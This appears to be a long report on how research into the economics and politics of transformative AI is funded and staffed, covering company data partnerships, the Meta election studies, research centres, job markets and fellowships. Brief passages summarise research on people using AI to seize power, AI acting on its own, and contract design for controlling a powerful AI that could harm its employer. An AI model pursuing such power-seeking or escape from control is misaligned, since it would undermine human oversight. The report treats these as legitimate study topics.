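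Even perfect usage data would be of limited use for research on TAI, because they record what people do with current AI. Records of how much AI speeds up the companies' own research would be more informative, because Becker's first question is when AI will sharply accelerate work on AI itself. None of the programmes offers such records in its published terms. Theorists need data least, and scholars who want to run experiments with a released model can usually pay for access. Economists who study how AI is spreading through the economy therefore depend most on the companies.

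### Departures from OpenAI's economic research team

The clearest warning so far about independence came from Tom Cunningham, the economist now at METR, who left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which draws on reporting by *WIRED*. At least one other member of the team had also left. Unnamed sources said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on job losses and preferred good news, such as a finding that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

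Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it also puts AI into the world. A spokesperson denied that the company suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji.

These accounts are compatible, because a team can grow while its managers hold back unwelcome results. But the evidence of suppression is mostly second-hand, and eWeek identifies no study that OpenAI blocked. Still, Kwon's message suggests that managers considered more than research quality when deciding what to publish. Outside scholars have more freedom than employees, but those in the Exchange must still submit their papers for company review.

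It is also hard to tell which findings a company would want to hide, so readers cannot simply discount the good news. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear about AI to get regulations that favour it, so a forecast of mass unemployment could look as self-interested as an optimistic one. Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, a member of OpenAI's Exchange, is best known for finding that chatbots had barely changed Danish workers' pay or hours. That finding is awkward for a company selling productivity gains but helpful to one trying to calm fears about jobs.

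### The Meta election studies

The most thoroughly documented collaboration between social scientists and a technology company took place around the 2020 American election. Meta, then called Facebook, worked with 17 outside academics led by Talia Stroud, a communication scholar at the University of Texas, and Joshua Tucker, the New York University political scientist who later helped lead the APSA task force. With users' consent, the team had some people leave the platforms for a time, showed others posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm, and hid reshared posts from others. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* found that removing political ads from some participants' feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization or turnout.

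The academics accepted no pay from Meta, though the company paid for the studies. Meta claimed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger wrote that he counted the word "independent" 18 times in the company's press release.

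Meta and the academics had also invited an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, who spent more than 500 hours in meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. He explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics chose the methods and had the final say on interpretation, but Meta kept the raw data, could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and would not let them invent new features to test.

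One team asked Meta for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, since another team in the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

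Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers privately expected the experiments to show small effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. The advice may have been innocent, since those papers were also the quickest to write. But the first headlines suited Meta, and a broader study of the information on Facebook had to wait, even though its lead author, an assistant professor, needed it for tenure.

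Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team raise a more serious problem, which is that the first papers did not disclose 63 temporary measures Meta introduced against harmful content during the study. If these measures reduced harmful content in the ordinary feed, comparing it with a chronological feed would make Meta's algorithm look less harmful than it normally was.

They also object to how researchers decided which results counted. When people left Facebook, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6 per cent, with a p-value of 0.015, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference about 15 times in 1,000. But the team had tested many outcomes, and anyone who tests 20 things that have no effect should expect about one to pass the usual limit of 0.05 by luck. Correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers did not call the result significant. Meta's earlier papers on the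 benefits of its products had used looser standards, and one had accepted anything below 0.1. The correction was good practice, and the fault lies with the looser standards in Meta's earlier papers, which the outside academics did not set.

González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) defend their work in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. They agree that companies have too much power over data, but strongly reject the charge that they gave Meta "control over the coding of variables" or joined an effort to absolve the company. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that when academics use a platform's own classifiers and categories, others cannot replicate the findings, and that the hidden measures put the data themselves in doubt.

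Both sides can be partly right. An academic may write the whole analysis and still rely on Meta's judgement of which websites are untrustworthy, just as the economist studying tax returns relies on the AI company's labels. The critics have shown that outsiders cannot verify the results, but not that the results are wrong. Researchers also cannot settle the matter with a second study, because there was no partnership for the 2024 election, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*.

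Company support may also have affected what the wider field studied. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals, and found that 49 per cent had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Such ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation than in research on how platforms work. This pattern benefits companies that would rather blame users than their products, but it could also arise because companies readily share data on users and keep their algorithms secret. The study also defined ties broadly, so an article about Twitter counted if one of its authors had written a paper with a Google employee a few years earlier.

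A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 per cent of the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more of these articles almost always had company ties. The economics of AI is a much younger field, but the overlap between the companies' lists suggests that support there could become similarly concentrated.

### Four safeguards

When the election project began, Facebook (2020) promised that pre-registration would let people check that nobody had hidden results. Researchers who pre-register a study publish their hypotheses and methods before they see the data, so they cannot test fifty outcomes and report the best three. Pre-registration does not stop a company from looking at its data privately before proposing a collaboration, or from changing its product during the study, as Meta did. One of the election papers listed about three dozen departures from its plan.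 Pre-registration also doesn't help theorists, because they have no data to collect.

The right to publish protects a scholar against an outright veto. The election researchers secured it at the start, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. OpenAI's terms are weaker because scholars in the Exchange control their design and analysis but coordinate publication with the company to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A company could use "appropriate context" to delay almost any paper. A scholar would be safer with a contract that gave OpenAI 30 days to point out private information and then let her publish. Google's unrestricted money avoids most of this problem because there is no agreed project to review, though a scholar who hopes for a second award may still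 be careful.

Pooled funds separate scholars from the companies that pay for their work. Several donors contribute to one fund and a board of academics chooses the projects, so no donor can reward a friend or punish a critic. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, proposed a similar arrangement for Social Science One, in which charitable foundations paid for the research and Facebook supplied only the data. Although the funding was independent, the data arrived late and incomplete. To fix this, Bak-Coleman and O'Connor's team proposes that independent boards decide who may use secure "clean rooms", where researchers can analyse sensitive data without taking copies away, as they already do with American census data.

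A theorist who studies transformative AI does not need AI companies' data, so a pooled fund would remove most of her conflict of interest. It would also address Anthropic's complaint about administering small grants, because someone else would administer them. One per cent of the company's $200 million would pay for 40 awards of $50,000. But a board of established economists might still prefer studies of current AI.

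Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, and researchers often neglect it. In the count of social media articles, 49 per cent of papers had company ties, but readers could find those ties in only 20 per cent of all papers. Of the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42 per cent had ties that the journals' rules covered. Editors with company ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published articles mentioned the editors' ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could see only public records, so ties are probably more common than these figures show.

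Even full disclosure leaves readers to guess how much a tie to a company matters. Disclosure works best when an editor can respond by finding a referee without such ties. Editors can do this in labour economics, which has thousands of specialists. But perhaps only a few dozen people could judge a paper on transformative AI, and several of the best known have worked for AI companies, so the editor may have to choose between a referee with a conflict of interest and one who does not know the subject.

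## Research centres in universities, non-profits and government

A grant usually ends with the project it pays for, and the people working on it then have to find other jobs. A research centre combines many grants and gifts to employ people to study one subject beyond a single project. Several universities and non-profits now have centres that study TAI at least part of the time, and the British government launched its own in June 2026. Most of these centres are young and small, and two well-known ones at Oxford have already closed.

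### What a centre provides

Three professors who each win enough money to pay a postdoc for one year would normally advertise three one-year jobs. If their funders agree, a centre director can combine the money into one three-year job, which gives the postdoc time to publish a journal article before applying for the next post. A centre with savings can also cover someone's salary for a few months between grants.

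Colleagues matter more in this subject than in most, because economists who model TAI have to keep up with AI research and few people in an economics department can help them. Before Korinek joined the University of Virginia, he warned his future colleagues that he was moving his research from financial crises to AI, and they supported him. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) describes how Korinek then kept up with the technology through the university's Human and Machine Intelligence Group, whose members come from many fields.

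A regular seminar also helps. A doctoral student can learn of a flaw in her model in an hour, instead of waiting six months for a referee to find it. But she is less likely to learn that her premise is weak if everyone in the room shares it, which is a danger at a centre whose staff all expect TAI soon.

Companies prefer to sign data agreements with institutions, whose lawyers can promise to keep the records secure. Hardly any scholar would spend 200 hours negotiating an agreement for one paper, but if members of a centre write ten papers with the same data, the negotiation takes only 20 hours per paper. Administrators also save researchers time. For the NBER's 2025 conference on TAI and the book that followed, Agrawal and colleagues thank two people at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab for organisational help and an editor at the NBER. Without them, the three professors would have spent more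 of that year booking hotel rooms and checking proofs.

A well-known centre adds some prestige to a young scholar's work, but it cannot grant her tenure, and its director can vote on her tenure only if he is also a professor in her department.

### University centres and the NBER

The NBER's digital economics and AI initiative is a network whose members keep their university jobs and salaries, so its money can go on meetings and books. This makes it cheap to run, but it doesn't help someone who needs a salary. Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, founded it with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Sloan and Microsoft now fund it, and Catherine Tucker and Avi Goldfarb lead it. Outsiders can submit papers to its regular AI conference, but the organisers assigned the papers for the 2025 conference on TAI.

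Stanford's Digital Economy Lab employs predocs, postdocs and research scientists, among others, with university, foundation and company money. Its work on current AI includes a payroll study of young workers, and its work on TAI includes a course on its economics. This mix suits young economists, who can publish an empirical paper while working on a riskier one that has no data.

The University of Virginia's Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, or EconTAI, is the most specialised of the university centres. Korinek, its faculty co-director, told Cole that its subject is "not yesterday's AI, but tomorrow's AI". Its members study TAI and run scenario-planning workshops for staff and students across the university, to help them work out how rapid AI progress would affect their own fields. The workshops can reach political scientists and lawyers who would never apply for a job in TAI research,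 though most participants presumably return to their previous work rather than start research on TAI.

MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work is named after its donors, James and Cathleen Stone. Its directors, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, study how technology changes wages and jobs, and whether governments and companies can steer it to help workers. Little of this work is about TAI. A student who wants to write about TAI there would have to persuade well-informed sceptics, including Acemoglu and Johnson, but their criticism might improve the paper.

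Autor, one of the centre's directors, became head of MIT's economics department on 1 July 2026 (Daniel 2026, *David Autor named head of the Department of Economics*). A department head helps decide which fields to advertise jobs in, so his influence extends beyond the centre's budget. One new tenure-track post in the economics of AI could help a young scholar more than several years of seminars.

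None of these centres is mainly for political scientists. The closest university model is the Huth Initiative for a New Political Economy, which the London School of Economics officially launched in October 2026. According to STICERD's *Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion marks official launch of LSE's Huth Initiative* (2026), a £10 million gift from a former student, Johannes Huth, funds the initiative, which will bring together economists, political scientists and philosophers to develop a new economic paradigm. Aghion's launch lecture was about AI and growth, but the initiative is not a TAI centre. It shows that a university will house economists and political scientists together if a donor pays for it.

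### Non-profits outside the university

Political scientists who study TAI are more likely to work at a non-profit, and GovAI is the main one. It relies heavily on Coefficient Giving and other donors concerned about AI risk. It employs researchers on fixed terms and hosts fellows for shorter periods. Many of its publications concern rules for companies that develop AI now, such as what they should test before releasing a model. Its researchers usually choose these topics because they expect much stronger AI, so how much of GovAI's work counts as TAI research depends on whether one classifies it by subject or by motive.

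Forethought, a small group in Oxford, publishes almost entirely on TAI. Its best-known members are the philosopher William MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI could speed up its own development. In 2025 Davidson and two colleagues examined how a head of state or company executive might use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs willing soldiers and officials. If AI systems could replace them, a few people who controlled the systems might not need anyone else's help. Scholars of coups have decades of evidence on why soldiers refuse orders and could say which parts of this argument are consistent with it. But Forethought published the study online, where a specialist in civil-military relations might never come across it.

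The Windfall Trust studies how to share the gains from advanced AI. Its name recalls the "windfall clause", a 2020 proposal by GovAI researchers that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. For example, a company might promise a fifth of all profits above 1 per cent of world output. If world output were $110 trillion and the company made $2.2 trillion in profit, it would owe $220 billion. Economists could study how such a promise would affect investment, and political scientists could study who would be able to enforce it, since the company might by then be richer than most governments.

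RAND is far larger and gets most of its funding from US government contracts, though Open Philanthropy gave it more than $15 million in 2023 for work that included AI. Some of its researchers study the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence. In 2025 two of them, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, listed five problems it could create for national security: it might produce a decisive weapon, shift power between states, help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, act on its own, or make rival governments nervous enough to start a war. These are familiar subjects in international relations, so a specialist in deterrence could start work on them without retraining. RAND can also move her to another project if interest in TAI fades, which a small TAI centre cannot do.

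Non-profits expect faster work than universities do. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, advertised for a researcher on the economics of AI, it expected two to four "leading reports" in a year. An economist is unlikely to publish that many articles in top journals in six years. Reports reach readers while the subject is still current, but university hiring committees may give little credit for them. As a result, someone who spends three years at a non-profit may find it hard to return to a university department.

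### The UK's AI Economics Institute

The British government's AI Economics Institute has a direct connection to tax records and the people who set taxes, which neither a university nor a non-profit can offer. The Chancellor at the time, Rachel Reeves, announced it in her Mais Lecture, a yearly speech on economic policy, and ministers launched it on 8 June 2026. The government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), modelled on the AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems for dangers. Simon Johnson chairs the institute and works with a director, a chief economist and an advisory board. The institute advises on evidence and does not set policy.

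It absorbed the government's Future of Work Unit. In January the unit had found that hiring was falling faster in occupations more exposed to AI, but it could not tell whether AI was the cause, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Better data might settle that question. More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share information on how they use AI, and the institute keeps the unit's access to LinkedIn data. It is also exploring what the tax authority and the Office for National Statistics could provide. The tax authority has pay records for nearly every employee in the country, which economists could use to compare pay and hiring at companies that adopted AI early with those at similar companies that did not. Data from only the companies that volunteered would be a poor guide, because companies that have replaced many of their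 staff with AI may be less willing to take part.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement with the government at the launch. The companies promised "close collaboration" and insights into how people use AI in Britain, and the government promised to set up a working group with them by the end of June. A body that combined usage data from all four could follow workers who switch products, which no single company can do. But the statement does not commit the companies to share any particular data, and it builds partly on what they already publish.

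The twelve priority research questions in the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026) are mostly about current AI. Eight cover the effects of AI as they appear, for example on wages, trade and competition between companies. The other four cover models and scenarios, including how AI might develop and what this would do to output, jobs and public finances. The scenarios are to cover the long term as well as the next few years, so a theorist who studies wages under TAI could contribute to them. A specialist in international relations could help study Britain's dependence on foreign computing power and supply chains. None of the questions is about whether AI would shift power from citizens to governments or companies.

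The AI Economics Institute plans to commission research from outside scholars in its priority areas and to hire specialists alongside civil servants. It advertised its director's post at £105,000 to £162,500 a year and said that most posts would be outside London. Applicants for director had to be British, Irish or Commonwealth citizens, or belong to certain groups of Europeans and Turks with rights in Britain. If the same rules apply to research posts, most American economists can take part only through commissioned research.

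The institute will publish only "selected analysis", which is a drawback for anyone who hopes to return to a university. An economist could spend two years studying tax revenue under TAI and then be unable to show the work to a hiring committee. Before they start, commissioned researchers should therefore get a written agreement that lets them publish, as they should with a company.

On 22 July, six weeks after the institute's launch, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he was breaking up DSIT, one of the institute's two parent departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office but did not mention the AI Economics Institute. DSIT had advertised the director's job, and applications were open for another 12 days. The new director was to finish the institute's business case and pay arrangements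 with DSIT. The department had existed for little more than three years, according to Times Higher Education's *Editor’s note* (2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake because coordination would be harder across three departments with wider responsibilities.

The institute survived, and on 31 August the new Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed plans to share information and evidence with other G7 countries, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. At the Budget in late October, he gave the institute an additional £23 million (government answer in UK Parliament's *Labour Market*, 2026). If a researcher costs £100,000 a year, including pension and office, that would pay for 46 researchers for five years. A tenth of it would fund six outside projects at £350,000 each, the minimum for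 the research council's standard grants.

The table compares how outsiders can get into each of these centres and how much of the work is about TAI.

| Centre | Main discipline | Way in for an outsider | Work on TAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBER initiative | Economics | Submit a conference paper | Some |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Economics | Predoc, postdoc or research post | Some |
| Virginia's EconTAI | Economics | Workshops, for people at the university | Nearly all |
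| MIT Stone Center | Economics | Predoc or postdoc | Little |
| GovAI | Political science and policy | Research post or fellowship | Most, judged by motive |
| Forethought | Philosophy and economics | Research post | Nearly all |
| Windfall Trust | Economic policy | Research post | Most |
| RAND's work on general AI | International relations | Research post | All of this part, little of RAND |
| UK AI Economics Institute | Economics | Government post or commissioned study | Long-term scenarios |

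### Founders, donors and short contracts

Many centres outside government depend on one person as heavily as government centres depend on the prime minister. Founders bring in donors, choose the subject and attract the first staff. They are also the people other employers most want to hire. By September 2026 Korinek was leading research at Anthropic while co-directing EconTAI, and the Stone Center's directors included the head of MIT's economics department and the chair of a British government institute. Each additional job adds to the centre's influence but leaves its director less time for postdocs. GovAI managed its dependence on its founder better than most, carrying on under Ben Garfinkel after Dafoe left for Google DeepMind.

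Dependence on one donor is harder to avoid, because so few donors pay for this work. It also forces a choice about how long a centre should last. If a university invests a £10 million gift like Huth's and spends 4 per cent a year, it can employ four researchers at £100,000 each more or less indefinitely. If it spends the gift over five years, it can employ 20 researchers, but only for those five years. A donor who expects TAI within ten years will prefer the second plan, since research that arrives in 2050 would come too late to be useful. The researchers then get short contracts, and anyone who doubts that TAI is close has a good reason not to apply.

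Short contracts are common. In August 2026 NIESR's *Senior Economist (Fixed Term, 6 Months)* (2026) advertised a six-month post at a British research institute at £45,000 a year. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Research Associate (Fixed Term)* advertised a postdoctoral post in economics that starts on 5 January 2027 and is funded for nine months, with another year possible if funding allows. Neither job is about TAI, but both show the terms a centre has to improve on. Universities do most of their hiring in autumn and winter for posts that begin the following summer or later. The person Cambridge hires would therefore have to apply for their next academic job before starting this one to be sure of having one when the nine months end.

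### The closures at Oxford

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, and it became the first academic home for much of the research on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy promised it up to £13.3 million in 2018, but the institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and fundraising and froze both in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024 despite its funding.

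The institute's members blamed bureaucracy for its closure. Anders Sandberg, who had worked there since its early years, wrote in its final report that the faculty's slow procedures had gradually suffocated an organisation used to moving fast. He mentioned a small grant that took 308 emails to make usable after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also admitted that he and his colleagues had put too little effort into university politics and relations with the faculty. Oxford said only that it regularly reviews how to organise its research and had decided to close the institute after such a review.

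The faculty's account is much less detailed, but its concerns are easy to imagine. It was legally responsible for staff who mostly did not teach its students, and many of them worked on subjects, such as biosecurity, that it could not judge. If a donor had left, the faculty would have had to deal with the redundancies. The institute's reputation also suffered in January 2023, when Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s. The freeze had begun more than two years earlier, so the email controversy cannot explain it, but it is unlikely to have helped end it.

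A hiring freeze alone can close a centre. If 24 researchers have three-year contracts ending at evenly spaced dates, eight leave each year, and after three years nobody is left. The most employable people tend to leave first, which makes the centre harder to defend. Donors cannot stop this by giving more, because the centre is not allowed to spend the money on new staff. Before making a large gift, a donor could ask the university to guarantee the centre's right to hire for a fixed number of years. Alternatively, the donor could pay for a few permanent posts that a faculty cannot let lapse.

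GovAI escaped the hiring freeze by leaving the University of Oxford in 2021, a year after the freeze began. As an independent non-profit it could hire when it liked, but it gave up its Oxford affiliation, easy access to doctoral students and the chance that a faculty might one day make some of its posts permanent.

The Global Priorities Institute opened in 2018 with the philosopher Hilary Greaves as its first director. It employed philosophers and economists to study how people can do the most good with limited resources. It outlasted the Future of Humanity Institute but closed in 2025. Both institutes belonged to the same faculty and depended on Open Philanthropy, so their closures are not independent evidence about universities in general. The Future of Humanity Institute's quarrels also do not explain why the Global Priorities Institute closed.

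The closure mattered to economists because the Global Priorities Institute was one of the few places that had paid them to study TAI before the topic became popular. In 2020 it published a survey by Philip Trammell and Korinek of how existing growth models behave when machines can do most work, three years before the NBER issued a version. Greaves could return to a professorship at Oxford, but researchers on fixed contracts had to look for other jobs. Trammell took a postdoc at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab.

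## Academic jobs, fellowships and careers outside the university

Trammell's next job was at a centre that already worked on TAI. Such centres have few posts, so most scholars who want to stay in the subject need a department to hire them. Economics and political science departments are advertising fewer jobs than before, and they seldom ask for someone who studies AI.

### Vacancies in political science

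Employers posted 262 jobs on the American Political Science Association's board between January and June 2026, 93 of them tenure-track (APSA 2026). In the same months of 2025 they posted 280, of which 97 were tenure-track. Both totals are small because departments advertise most of their permanent posts in the autumn, and most jobs posted in spring are temporary.

APSA's *eJobs Data* (2026) records 503 jobs posted in the busier months from September 2025 to February 2026, including 265 on the tenure track, down from 582 and 313 a year earlier. Counting January and February only once, the total for the ten months to June 2026 was 650 jobs, 10 per cent fewer than the 721 in the same months a year earlier.

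The Midwest Political Science Association runs a job board with more adverts and publishes figures for a complete year. MPSA (2025) counted 1,188 full-time academic posts in the United States from July 2024 to June 2025. Of these, 653 were tenured or tenure-track, 295 were visiting, teaching or similar posts, and 240 were postdocs and other fellowships. Only 408 of the 653 were solely for assistant professors, the rank at which new PhDs normally start. The total was 9 per cent higher than the year before, but the count ends before the decline APSA recorded in autumn 2025.

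### Vacancies in economics

The academic job market has been worse for economists over the past few years. The American Economic Association (AEA) runs the main job board, Job Openings for Economists. The commentator Brunet counted 631 permanent academic openings there in 2022 and about 400 in 2025.

Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025) reproduces a summary by the economist John List, who put total job listings 20 per cent below 2024. Listings for full-time academic posts in the United States fell by 33 per cent and those for federal government jobs by 71 per cent, while consulting, banking and other private employers advertised about as much as usual. According to a *Financial Times* column quoted in Jayakumar's *Economists are facing a recession* (2026), American academic postings halved between 2019 and 2025.

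Economics listings were 14.4 per cent lower in the first half of 2025 than a year before, according to an AEA notice in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2025). Political science postings that spring fell by almost the same proportion, from 328 to 280.

Cawley, Perlman and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of hiring plans of U.S. Economics Departments*, found that 30 per cent of departments were under a hiring freeze, as were 35 per cent of those that award PhDs. The PhD departments expected to hire an average of 0.66 assistant professors in 2025–26, compared with 1.06 the year before.

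*Survey of the Labor Market for New Ph.D. Hires in Economics 2026-2027* (Kamal, Jebaraj and Kali, 2026) counted 98 planned tenure-track hires and 336 new PhDs looking for work. Employers who did not answer the survey are also hiring, so a candidate's chance of a tenure-track job is not simply the ratio of these numbers, 29 per cent. Of the 394 new economists who looked for jobs for 2025–26, 353 found one, and 57 per cent of those went to academic institutions. But permanent research posts, where scholars can choose their own subjects, are scarce.

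### Few adverts ask for AI

Neither association's job market reports give the number of adverts that ask for expertise in AI's effects. MPSA's figures allow a rough guess for political science, because employers can select up to two specialisms for each advert. In 2024–25 they selected science and technology policy 36 times, science and technology politics (within international relations) 14 times, and politics and information technology 4 times. Even if all 54 selections came from different adverts and meant AI, they would make up less than 5 per cent of the 1,188 posts. A third of the adverts named no specialism, so some departments may have been open to candidates who study AI.

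Some academic posts focus on AI, such as Ohio State University's *Assistant Professor in AI & Politics*, but job lists have no obvious category for them. APSA's *Political Science Jobs* (2026) sorted August's 224 adverts under twelve headings, none for AI or technology.

Economists classify job adverts by the same subject codes they use for papers. The nearest code to AI in the AEA's *JOE Listings* (2026) is O3, which covers innovation, research and development, technological change and intellectual property. Bentley University listed O3 among the codes for a chair in free enterprise, so the number of O3 adverts is a very poor measure of demand for people who study AI.

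Demand can change quickly, as it has in philosophy. Lassiter (2026), in *AI in the philosophy job market*, used an AI model to search the discipline's main job board for AI and related terms. The share of adverts that mentioned them rose from about 1 per cent in 2013 to 16 per cent in 2025. Lassiter estimates the error at 10 to 15 per cent of each year's figure. The same search would be less useful in economics, because departments that mention machine learning often want someone who uses it as a statistical method.

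Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026) predicts that the rush to hire will produce many weak appointments, since few philosophers know the subject well. The risk is greater for TAI. If twenty economics departments advertised for a TAI specialist in the same year, several would have to appoint somebody who had only just started reading about it, and might then employ that person for thirty years.

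### Why hiring by subfield matters

A department usually decides which field to hire in before it sees applicants, often because the person who taught that field has left. In the August list, Aquinas College wanted an assistant professor of American politics to teach three courses a semester, including upper-level courses on institutions such as the presidency and Congress. A political scientist who wrote her dissertation on how governments might treat citizens whose work they no longer need could apply, but she would have to convince the college that she was mainly a scholar of American politics.

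Some TAI topics fit the existing fields much better. A dissertation on how AI might upset nuclear deterrence, for example, belongs in international security, which was the most common specialism within international relations on MPSA's job board, with 61 selections. Candidates can also apply for posts open to any subfield. These made up 144 of MPSA's faculty jobs, though more than two-fifths of them were off the tenure track.

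Economists have some choice about which field they present their work in, and the choice can matter a good deal. The departments that answered Kamal and colleagues' survey had 38 labour economists looking for work, while the responding employers planned only 4 tenure-track hires in that field. In microeconomics there were 22 job seekers and 11 planned hires. Someone who models wages under TAI could present the work as labour economics or microeconomics, and would do better to stress the microeconomic theory if these numbers are typical.

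When departments hire by field, a candidate's chances also depend partly on lucky timing. If a PhD-granting department rotates among five fields and hires an average of 0.66 people a year, it recruits in each field about once every seven and a half years, and a scholar who finishes her PhD the year after her field's turn cannot wait for the next one.

### Courses and supervision for students

Students can now learn the subject without a local expert. The Stanford lab's course covers growth, wages and the distribution of power, and BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety mainly online, has run a course on the economics of TAI. Students on such courses get a reading list and meet others with the same interest, but they still need to find a stipend and a dissertation supervisor elsewhere.

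*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, an online guide for newcomers, suggests pairing an economist and a computer scientist as supervisors. It also recommends choosing a research question only after asking people who work on AI policy what research they need, and contacting junior staff first because they are most likely to reply. One of its writers reports many fellowship rejections.

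The guide includes a question from a list by the UK's AI Security Institute that would suit a cautious student well. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that when an employer does not know everything an agent could do, the highest guaranteed payoff comes from a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of what it produces. With a share of 20 per cent, for example, an agent that earns $50 must have produced $250, so the employer keeps $200 whatever the agent did to get there. But the proof assumes that no action available to the agent can severely harm the employer. An advanced AI system might be able to cause such harm, and the question is which contract would then be best.

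A student who answered that would have a paper on controlling powerful AI. Any theorist could referee it, and she could apply for jobs in microeconomics. According to the guide, economists may find it hard to publish models in which the worst outcome is extinction, because they prefer to study trade-offs. Assuming a large but finite harm instead would partly avoid this problem, but it would make the model somewhat less realistic.

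Political science students have fewer options. The two courses are about economics, and MPSA's board listed only three predoctoral fellowships in a year. A student interested in how TAI would affect states will probably have to build her own reading list and find funding from a donor concerned with AI risk.

### Fellowships and postdocs for early-career scholars

The payments company Stripe offers the fellowship most directly aimed at young scholars of TAI. The first call closed in April 2025 and offered 15 to 20 places to graduate students and early-career researchers in any country. Each fellow would receive at least $10,000, a trip to a conference in San Francisco and possible access to data from Stripe and its customers. Applicants did not have to be economists, have experience in the subject or propose a project, and they could finish the form in under half an hour.

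Stripe said it was particularly interested in forward-looking research on TAI, and it did not require an experiment. This makes its fellowship one of the few awards open to a theorist who has not yet published. Twenty grants of $10,000 cost $200,000, the same as one of the largest awards from AI at Work, so Stripe can afford to fund people who may not produce useful work on AI.

At the prices assumed earlier, $10,000 would release an assistant professor from only about half of one course. Stripe encouraged graduate students with a specific idea to ask for enough to replace a term of work as a teaching or research assistant, which could give them several free months. The conference may matter more than the money to someone whose department has nobody else working on AI.

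A postdoc gives a young scholar far more time than a small grant. MPSA's job board listed 192 postdoctoral fellowships in 2024–25. Public policy was the largest field among all the fellowships listed, with 54, more than double the year before. Research on AI can fit more easily into public policy than into American politics. In economics, a scholar who wants to work on TAI full time depends mostly on centres such as Stanford's.

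### Visiting posts and sabbaticals for faculty

Established scholars mainly need time. The University of Chicago offered visiting fellows housing and living costs for the spring quarter of 2026, plus up to $25,000 for research. Fellows were to develop experiments on how AI affects workers in companies, schools and governments, and to help organise a conference with people from outside academia. Early-career economists could also apply, but the programme had little to offer theorists of transformative AI.

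Many American universities let a tenured professor take a sabbatical of one term at full pay or a year at half pay about every seventh year. A professor who earns $150,000 and takes the full year needs $75,000 to make up her salary. A teaching buyout covering all four of her courses would cost the same, but she would still have to sit on committees. Topping up a sabbatical is therefore the better purchase for a funder who wants a respected labour economist or scholar of war to spend a year learning about AI, provided the professor has one due.

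The tenure track is the least supported stage. A new assistant professor of economics earned $130,650 on average in Kamal and colleagues' survey, or $783,900 over six years before benefits. Stripe's basic grant is about 1 per cent of that six-year total. It can help her write a paper but cannot create her post, and the department that does will judge her largely by her journal articles. Political scientists have too little support at every stage, from the first course onwards.

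### From universities to AI companies and METR

AI companies offer economists an alternative to university jobs, though so far their best-known recruits already had tenure. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that between May and July 2026, Google hired Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of Virginia. All three had published on the possible economic benefits of highly advanced AI and are on leave from their universities.

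Korinek's route took more than a decade. He told Cole that he switched to AI in 2015. He already had an established record in another field, which made the switch safe, and a student choosing the same subject would not have such a record. By the time Anthropic asked him to lead its research on TAI, he was one of the best-known people in the subject. His latest paper concludes that full automation of AI research could set off explosive growth in as little as three years.

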